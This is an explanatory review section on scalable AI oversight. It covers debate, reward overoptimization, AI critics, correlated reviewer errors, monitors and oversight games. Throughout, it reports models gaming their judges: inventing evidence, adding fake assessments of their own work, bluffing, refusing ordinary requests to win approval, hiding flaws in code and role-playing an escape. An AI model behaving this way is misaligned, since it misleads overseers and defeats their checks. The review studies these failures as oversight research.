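In these experiments, debate helps when the stronger model knows something relevant that the judge doesn't, and the judge can check enough of it to avoid being misled. A wider capability gap tends to give the stronger model more to offer but makes its arguments harder to check. That would explain why debate didn't help Kenton and colleagues' strongest and weakest judges, for opposite reasons. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at an intermediate gap, though they call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. Their human judges, who presumably faced the widest gap, improved more than most of the model judges.

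General ability is therefore a poor guide to whether debate will work. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a particular critic and judge on the kind of work they will oversee, using examples with known answers. The test would show whether the critic spots errors better than the judge, and whether the judge still checks for itself after reading the critique.

Such a test is practical for code that people can run. Work beyond any human expert would have no answer key for measuring the critic's advantage. A judge could then appear to benefit from a critic while only deferring to it, and its verdicts would be no more reliable than the critic's.

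## What happens when a model is trained against a weaker judge

When a judge's approval becomes a model's reward, the model learns to give more of whatever the judge approves, including any kind of wrong answer the judge fails to catch. One-off judging experiments can't show this effect, because they measure how often a judge is right about the answers a model already gives, and training changes those answers.

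Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to hard questions and 100 of them are right. The judge approves 95 of the right answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of 10%. It judges 905 answers correctly, yet almost half of the answers it approves are wrong. If training makes the model produce right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the approved set, its accuracy rises from 10% to 51%.

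Suppose those 90 wrong answers share a trick that always works on this judge. After one round of training, every remaining wrong answer uses the trick, so the false-acceptance rate is 100% even though the judge hasn't changed. Further rounds make the model worse, because the judge still rejects 5% of right answers but never rejects a wrong answer that uses the trick. After 20 rounds, the judge approves almost 99% of answers, but only 28% of all answers are right.

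### The true score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model predicts people's preferences, and overoptimization occurs when a chatbot's score from that model keeps rising but the chatbot's answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgments to measure this would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled examples to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers optimised a language model against those.

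The large reward model's score counted as the truth. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one that the small reward model liked best, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the small model's errors drag it down. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, then successfully tested it on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

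Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. Making the language model larger had surprisingly little effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. In this experiment, a wider gap did hardly any harm unless it came from a weaker judge. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model, though, neither capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and they warn that the trends may not hold for models that are.

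Giving the judge more training data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the improvement training can achieve grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no real improvement and risks making the answers worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum improvement by only about 41%.

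### People approve more wrong answers

Gao and colleagues left open whether this kind of training also produces answers that fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered two-choice questions about the QuALITY stories and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark.

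Training used automated rewards instead of human grades. For the story questions, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments for particular answers, and another was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python check answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had the story but only three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the code.

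| Reward in the experiment of Wen and colleagues | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitated verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

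After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first reward, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

People put as much effort into judging the trained models' answers as the earlier ones, but in each setup at least 71% of them made more errors on the trained models' answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models trained on the flawed reward had learned to present more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and to write programs that were hard to read but passed the tests people thought of.

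A classifier that reads a model's internal activations to catch deliberate deception also failed here. It had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model trained to sabotage its work, but it did little better than chance on these models, which were not trained to deceive.

The evaluators were short of time, and a 7-billion-parameter model is not too advanced for them to understand, so this experiment is more about limited attention than a capability gap.

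### Debate as a defence during training

Debate training rewards a second model for exposing the first one's mistakes. This should discourage reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* first showed that training debaters could make a judge more accurate, but its debaters defended assigned answers about a story the judge could not read. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies debate to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In its setup, the model works out its own answer and the judge sees the same problem.

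Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

In the baseline, the model (Alice) writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour. In debate, a second copy of the model (Bob) reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes, and Bob's reward is the share of votes against Alice. Training in both roles updates the same model. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run where Alice's reward depended solely on whether her answer was right.

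In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Kenton and colleagues also found that the judge's verdicts matched the truth steadily less well, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is guessing. Alice had learned to add text that posed as someone else's assessment of her solution, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained it. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

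With debate, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

| Training signal in the experiment of Kenton and colleagues | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. This percentage isn't comparable with the PGR figures for training on weak labels, because those measure the gap from the weak supervisor's own score.

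The two-point gain at the peak matters less than what happened afterwards, because a developer without an answer key would probably train past the baseline's best point. But part of debate's stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch went toward improving Alice's solutions, so she had less practice at persuading the judge over the same number of steps. Slower training alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

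Learning to fool a judge may also be easier than learning mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, models trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised. Models trained on the judge's approval lost much less of that approval on new problems. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil the model's behaviour on many others.

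The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode this instruction in both the baseline and debate, and accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. The researchers call this a mild test, and a model that had learned on its own to mislead its overseers might be harder to correct.

### Weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues then widened the capability gap by turning off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The baseline went wrong sooner, and a single critique from Bob protected this judge much less than it had protected the normal one.

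Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique raised the model's accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. Preliminary experiments found no benefit from a rebuttal for the normal judge. The weakened judge's verdicts started out less accurate, but with the rebuttal they deteriorated at about the same rate as the normal judge's had. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the judge's initial accuracy, which is what one-off experiments measure.

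Bob often bluffed and made up quotations when debating in front of the weakened judge, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. The extra turn helped even though neither side argued honestly, but it's unclear whether it would still help if the debaters got better at bluffing.

### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way. Bob was told to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher when Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely conceded.

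Bob was capable of doing better. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent, or changed too rarely in response to his arguments, for him to learn from them. If so, a stronger critic won't help much unless the judge can recognise a good argument.

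Wells and colleagues (2026) found more exploitation in a similar experiment. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated mathematics problems before a weaker judge. Its solutions became more accurate, but it increasingly won as a critic by raising spurious objections.

A model can learn to be right even while the judge's verdicts become unreliable, because training compares solutions with one another. If the critic gets the judge to reject 70% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, a right solution is still accepted three times as often as a wrong one. But the verdicts would be nearly useless for telling whether a particular solution is correct. A developer who only wants a better problem-solver might accept that, but someone who relies on the same judge to approve work after training couldn't.

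The judge may have held up better in one experiment than in the other because the set-ups differed. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model had largely mastered its easier problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Carro and colleagues review both experiments and call debate training promising, but they still consider it an open challenge to prevent exploitation of the judge.

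### A weak critic that doesn't grade

Another way to protect a weak overseer is to stop rewarding the model for the overseer's approval. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises the answer. Training then teaches the stronger model to answer as it would with the comment, even when it doesn't get one. The critic only has to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a missing condition.

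A 14-billion-parameter model trained with a much smaller critic from the same family raised its average score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.6% to 68.7%. With a different pair of models, the score on science questions from GPQA rose from 38.2% to 42.7%. The higher figures are the best results during training, and the GPQA score had fallen to 39.3% by the end.

Some of the benefit from comments may come from having a second try. In tests without any training, the 14-billion-parameter model followed the IFEval instructions at least once in 16 attempts on 77.8% of prompts, and on 90.8% when it revised each attempt using the critic's comments. When Jin and colleagues chose misleading comments, it still reached 88.0%. On GPQA, however, misleading comments eliminated the gain.

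Jin and colleagues used an answer key as well as the weak critic to choose what the model learned from. They kept a comment only if it was useful and the revised answer was correct. Their results show that a weaker model can give useful advice, but an overseer who can't tell which advice worked would need another way to filter it.

### Without an answer key

The other experiments also use tasks with known answers, or a stronger model whose judgments are treated as correct. This lets researchers see when reward and quality diverge. Someone overseeing work beyond their own ability would see only the reward. In the baseline of Kenton and colleagues, the reward was highest when the answers were getting worse.

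Using a stronger model in place of an answer key is also risky. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained language models against those judges. On a fixed set of answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first agreed with the standard slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring. Their agreement scores were 87.8 and 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement.

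After training, the order reversed. Models trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge received poor scores from gpt-oss-120b, as did those trained against smaller judges that didn't reason. Using a larger judge of this kind only delayed the decline. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the reasoning judge received very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, which looked like a success.

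When Liu and colleagues read the Llama model's answers, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and persuading the judge that refusing was right. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. The model won about 90% of that benchmark's creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a higher score than Gemini 2.5 had achieved. By training against a weak judge, it had learned to fool judges much more capable than itself. The researchers rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to warn it about the strategy, but that judge still didn't detect it.

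## AI reviewers: whether a more capable reviewer catches more

Replacing an AI reviewer with a more capable one is the simplest way to narrow a capability gap, and it isn't possible with people. Experiments that vary the reviewer mostly find that more capable ones catch more, although the Llama model's refusals were an exception. These gains are limited because the overseen system's flaws get harder to find as it improves, and because reviewers share blind spots.

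### Better critics, harder answers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five OpenAI language models, each more capable than the last, to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. People rated the larger models' critiques as more helpful. But larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. Even when people had found a flaw, models were less likely to write a helpful critique if a larger model had written the summary.

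Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, so the models' skill as critics grew faster than the difficulty of criticising their summaries. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and the researchers had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

The best model's critiques were less helpful than human ones, but they still helped people find more flaws. In one test, writers deliberately put a subtle flaw into their summaries. Reviewers who saw up to eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help. The writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% without assistance, so the reviewers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

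### Flaws that a model notices but doesn't explain

A critic is most useful to a human overseer if it can put the flaws it notices into words. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had each model write two answers to a question and compared three ways of choosing between them:

- Generation: pick one at random.
- Discrimination: pick the answer that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
- Critique: have the model criticise both answers and a person check the criticisms, then pick the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

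Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Picking at random between two of them gives a correct answer 50% of the time, and picking perfectly gives one 75% of the time, since both are wrong in a quarter of cases. If picking by the model's discrimination gives a correct answer 70% of the time and picking by its critiques only 60%, the critiques leave out information the model has about which answers are bad.

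Discrimination beat critique on summaries and logic puzzles, but critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the difference showed no sign of shrinking as models got larger, so a person who read only the critiques, even the best model's, would have missed some of what the model could detect. However, a model may give a summary a low rating because the style resembles a careless writer's, without having detected any particular flaw.

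### Model critics and code review

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code rather than summaries in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each program. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers did.

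Larger critics missed fewer bugs, but special training also made a big difference. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT without that training.

Planted bugs may differ from the ones models produce by accident. On code with natural errors that a person had already noticed, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

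AI critics that reported more problems caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. False alarms matter when a reviewer can block work, because people may start ignoring a reviewer that raises too many.

### When reviewers miss the same flaws

A second AI reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches flaws the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of flaws and either can block a program. If their misses are independent, both overlook 1% of flaws, so 10 out of 1,000 get through. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 100 get through, as many as with one reviewer.

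Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. A standard measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap is error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

c_obs is the share of cases in which the two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two independent reviewers that each catch 90% of flaws would both catch 81% and both miss 1%, so c_exp is 82%. If c_obs is 91%, k is 0.5 and both reviewers miss 55 of the 1,000 flaws.

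A weaker second reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one if it misses different flaws from the first reviewer. Suppose the first reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 flaws. If the second misses only 5% of the 1,000, but the first misses all of those too, 50 flaws get past both. If the second misses 30%, but independently of the first, only about 30 do.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a refined version of this measure, CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. The researchers applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of the trend.

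*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models more often chose the same wrong answer, as did models with the same developer or base architecture. One possible reason is that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, so even good models choose them. Even if this fairly benign explanation is right, a second reviewer that makes the same error will still miss it.

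The same problem arises when the reviewer resembles the model it reviews. In *Great Models Think Alike*, nine judges without an answer key assessed answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These are correlations, because the researchers couldn't make a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability.

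Larger panels don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the correct answer often lost the vote. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, though, because weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy.

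Mixing different kinds of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another type of automated grader and finds that their errors were correlated, even with more advanced language models.

### How many true labels a judge can replace

If a judge's errors are predictable, an overseer might try to correct for them. For example, to estimate a new model's accuracy, a developer could have an AI judge grade many answers and experts grade a small random sample of them. The developer could then use the sample to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it from the judge's average.

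Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert labelling this can save. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, each expert label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

labels without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They proved that r² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

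For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so its verdicts are 90% accurate, the same as the model's answers. Here r² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. The developer therefore needs about 560 expert labels instead of 1,000 for an equally precise estimate. A judge that accepts every answer is also 90% accurate but saves no labels.

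Without expert labels, a weaker judge can rank better models below worse ones. Suppose the judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model it grades correctly answers every question that the judge answers correctly. A better model avoids more of the judge's mistakes, and the judge marks each of those correct answers wrong.

In tests on exam questions and chatbot conversations, AI judges often saved much less than half of the expert labels an evaluation would otherwise need. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when the leading models of 2024 judged a far weaker model. A judge more capable than the model it evaluates can save more, up to three-quarters of the labels if it makes half as many mistakes as the model. A judge can also save more if its task is much easier than the model's, for example if it can run a program to see whether it works.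 But when judging is about as hard as answering, a developer evaluating a model better than any available judge still needs at least half the expert labels, and experts find such a model's work the hardest to grade.

### Nine monitors and a missing instruction

Reviewers can also miss flaws that are well within their ability to detect. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models as safety monitors. Each model read an exchange in which a user asked an assistant for a personal detail, and decided whether the assistant had revealed another customer's data instead.

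Xu controlled how visible the leaks were. At one extreme, the wrong value was as plausible as the right one, so no monitor could do better than guessing. At the other, it was the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type where the user had asked for a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked for such mismatches caught every leak with no false alarms.

The nine models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy on these obvious leaks, where guessing would score 50%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of harmless exchanges approved.) The models fell 30 to 49 points short of the perfect score, and the shortfall had no detectable link to a model's capability. With only nine models, though, the test could reliably detect only a large effect. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so it's also unclear how the leading models of late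 2026 would do.

Xu then added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the request. The average for the seven models in this test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the shortfall. The remaining 16 points are unexplained and could still reflect differences in ability. As expected, the added sentence made no difference when the leaks were impossible to detect.

Monitors could detect some of the previously undetectable leaks when they saw a second run of the same request with another customer's data changed. If the answer changed too, it must have come from that customer's data. Monitors scored 65.8% with both runs and 90.0% when Xu also told them to compare the two answers. When asked to imagine the second run instead, they stayed at 50.4%. A more capable monitor would have done no better without the second run, because the exchange alone didn't contain the evidence.

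### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a reviewer more to check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reading the reasoning could catch more misbehaviour than looking at actions alone, because models often mention in it that they are exploiting a flaw in their reward.

Recognising such a statement is easier than finding a mistake in a difficult argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find such mistakes, using 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions in numbered steps. Eight models, from the comparatively weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then judged whether each solution contained an error, with and without seeing the correct answer.

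The reviewers' balanced accuracy averaged 63.7% without the correct answer and 79.6% with it. These averages include reviewers both weaker and stronger than the models that wrote the solutions. When a solution's answer was wrong, knowing the correct one raised the share of flawed solutions that reviewers caught by 30 percentage points. Reviewers showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the answer key had mainly helped them check the conclusion.

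When the answer key was false and matched a solution's wrong answer, seven of the reviewers flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. Tests that give reviewers the correct answer can therefore greatly overstate how well they check reasoning. The reference labels were also uncertain, because the human and AI annotators agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

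### Supervising agents as they work

A reviewer that watches an agent also has to decide when to step in. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. A supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would succeed.

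To measure the effect, the researchers restored the simulation to that moment, made the replacement and let the agent finish five times. They compared its success rate with its rate in five continuations from its original action. The net score is the average improvement in percentage points, minus five points for each intervention.

| Supervisor | Net score, all 87 runs | Improvement on 62 failing runs | False alarms on 25 successful runs | Tokens written per check |
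|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 2 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 3 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 3 | 1,008 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was statistically tied with the best supervisor. Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they differed mainly in how well they chose and timed the replacement. The two best supervisors also wrote far more reasoning at each check, which may have mattered more than their general ability.

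GPT-6.1 Sol came last at live supervision, although it was among the best at diagnosing the same failures once it knew the run had failed. Its diagnoses raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 for its live interventions. While supervising, it tended to step in early and make the agent look something up, which did not prevent the agent from making the same mistake later. A developer who chose a supervisor for its skill at explaining past failures could therefore choose badly.

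The agents were small models making unintentional mistakes, and about two-thirds of the failing runs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash itself. Its high score shows that a model can correct many of its own errors when it reviews them at the right moment, but the test didn't include a small model supervising a much stronger one.

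## Fitted curves: oversight success as a function of the gap

Most oversight experiments test only a few pairs of overseer and overseen system, so developers have to guess how reliable oversight would be for any other pair. A formula that predicted the probability of success from the capability gap would remove some of that guesswork. Engels and colleagues made the main attempt to find one, and in May 2026 *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still cited their work as the study of this relationship.

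The curves were fitted to measure oversight the way other dangerous industries measure safety. The United States, for example, requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour and nuclear reactors to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Claims about overseeing superhuman AI rarely include any numbers.

### From games to ratings

In the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, a guard represents the overseer and an adversary represents an overseen system trying to evade oversight. Up to 14 language models played both roles, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to the early 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o. The researchers recorded how often the guard won in each of up to 196 pairings, including each model against itself.

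Each model then received two ratings per game, one as guard and one as adversary. A standard optimisation method found the ratings for which the Elo formula's predicted win rates were closest to the real ones.

This replaces 196 win rates with 28 ratings, but it works only if a guard that does well against one adversary does correspondingly well against the others. Shared blind spots would break that assumption. If a guard overlooks mistakes made by its own model family but catches those made by other models, a single rating can't describe its performance against both.

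Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a guard's rating can be compared with an adversary's in the same game, but not with a debate judge's in another game. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) also rates models separately in two roles, and treats the 400-point scale as just a convenient way to present odds.

Finally, the researchers plotted both ratings against each model's general ability, for which they used its Chatbot Arena rating. Each game therefore has two curves, one showing how much general ability helps a guard and the other how much it helps an adversary.

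### A sloping line between two plateaus

Engels and colleagues expect each curve to have up to three parts. Below some level of ability, models can't play the game at all, and being slightly more capable doesn't help, just as one toddler is no better than another at chess. Above some higher level, models already play as well as the game allows. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however intelligent they are. Between these levels, skill at the game rises in a straight line:

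$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

Here g is general ability, E(g) is the rating within the game, and E₁ and E₂ are the heights of the two plateaus. The slope α is how many game rating points a model gains for each point of general ability. If the lower plateau is at 1,000 and ends at a general ability of 1,150, and the slope is 2, a model with a general ability of 1,200 has a game rating of 1,100. If the upper plateau begins at a general ability of 1,300, no model can have a game rating above 1,300.

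The researchers say the straight middle part is a simplification. They use the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises every extra parameter, to decide whether the data justify keeping both plateaus, one or neither.

They tested the curve's shape on a counting game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then reaching 6, 11 and 16, because whatever number the opponent adds, the first player can add enough to bring the two moves' total to five. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other.

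The ratings showed all three parts of the curve. They were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability in the middle, and levelled off once models had discovered the winning strategy. Among the strongest models, first players had higher ratings than second players, as expected.

The counting game is a fair but easy test of the idea, because a game with a short perfect strategy is almost certain to have an upper plateau. Nobody knows such a strategy for spotting lies or bad code, so the game can't show where a guard's ability would level off in real oversight, or whether an adversary's would level off first.

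### Mafia and debate

The four oversight games produced four different pairs of curves.

| Game in the experiments of Engels and colleagues | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the adversary's | Rises |
| Debate, main dataset | Rises | Flat |
| Hidden flaws in code | Rises slowly | Rises faster than the guard's |
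| Role-played escape | Rises | Mostly flat |

In the party game Mafia, the guard model plays five villagers and the adversary plays one secret Mafia member. Each night the Mafia member eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors discuss who the Mafia member might be and vote someone out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and the Mafia member wins if only one villager is left. In this game, the guard's skill at detection and the adversary's skill at deception both improved roughly linearly with general ability, but detection improved faster.

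The researchers tried only this one arrangement of players, and they note that a different one could change the curves. The rules alone strongly affect who wins. If the game starts at night and the group votes out a random player each day, the villagers still win 7 games in 15. How far the guards' curve lies above or below the adversaries' therefore depends partly on the number of villagers, which has no equivalent in real oversight.

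In the debate game, the judge is the guard and the adversary model plays both debaters over three rounds. The adversary wins if the judge picks the wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges picked the right answer more often, but the debaters' capability made no difference.

Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' line to be flat, because a more persuasive model is more persuasive on both sides. They call the result promising because it suggests that a good judge can cope with very persuasive debaters. But this adversary puts half its effort into arguing for the truth, so the result is weak evidence about how a judge would do against a system that puts all its effort into misleading the judge. In Khan and colleagues' earlier story debates, judges even became more accurate as the debaters improved, which would appear in these graphs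 as a falling line for the adversary.

The pattern was similar for the QuALITY stories and for PrOntoQA, a logic dataset, but on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. The researchers also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Hidden flaws and a role-played escape

In the code game, the adversary tries to hide a flaw in a short program, and the guard reads the program and says whether it contains one. The adversary wins only if the flaw works and the guard misses it. Guards had a large advantage. Even the strongest adversaries won barely more than half their games against the weakest guards.

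The slopes were less reassuring, because general ability helped adversaries more than guards. Guards of quite different ability won about equally often against the same adversary. Engels and colleagues warn that a future model could be better at planting flaws than at finding them, unless the adversaries' curve plateaus first.

The steeper slope mostly reflects programming skill, though. Many attempts failed because the flaw didn't work, and stronger models produced more flaws that did. Working flaws from stronger models were no more likely to get past the guard than working flaws from weaker models.

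If that continued, the adversaries' curve would have to level off. Suppose a guard misses 40% of working flaws, whoever wrote them. An adversary that produces a working flaw in 30% of programs wins 12% of its games, and one that does so in 90% wins 36%. No adversary can win more than 40% without making its flaws harder to spot. It is not known whether models since early 2025 have learned to do that, and it can't be determined from the old curve.

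The scoring also makes guards look better than they are. When an adversary fails to produce a working flaw, the guard wins without detecting anything. The scoring doesn't penalize false alarms either, so a guard that flagged every program would win every game. Engels and colleagues describe the flaws as simpler than real ones and often obvious to a person. They add that even an error rate below 1% could be disastrous in software that matters to national security.

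In the last game, a role-play, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the monitor that has to stop it. Over five simulated months, both send their plans to a narrator, which turns them into a story and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. The narrator was always Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each pair of models played 50 games.

More capable monitors did better, while the would-be escapers' ratings stayed mostly flat. The researchers changed the instructions to make the game more realistic, but that had little effect. They suggest this may be because all the models came up with much the same mix of strategies.

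The narrator may be another reason, because a cleverer plan helps only if the narrator recognises that it is cleverer. This narrator also reused the same fictional scientist, apparently a character from a chatbot website, in about 12% of the games. The AI often escaped, but the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from that, because describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

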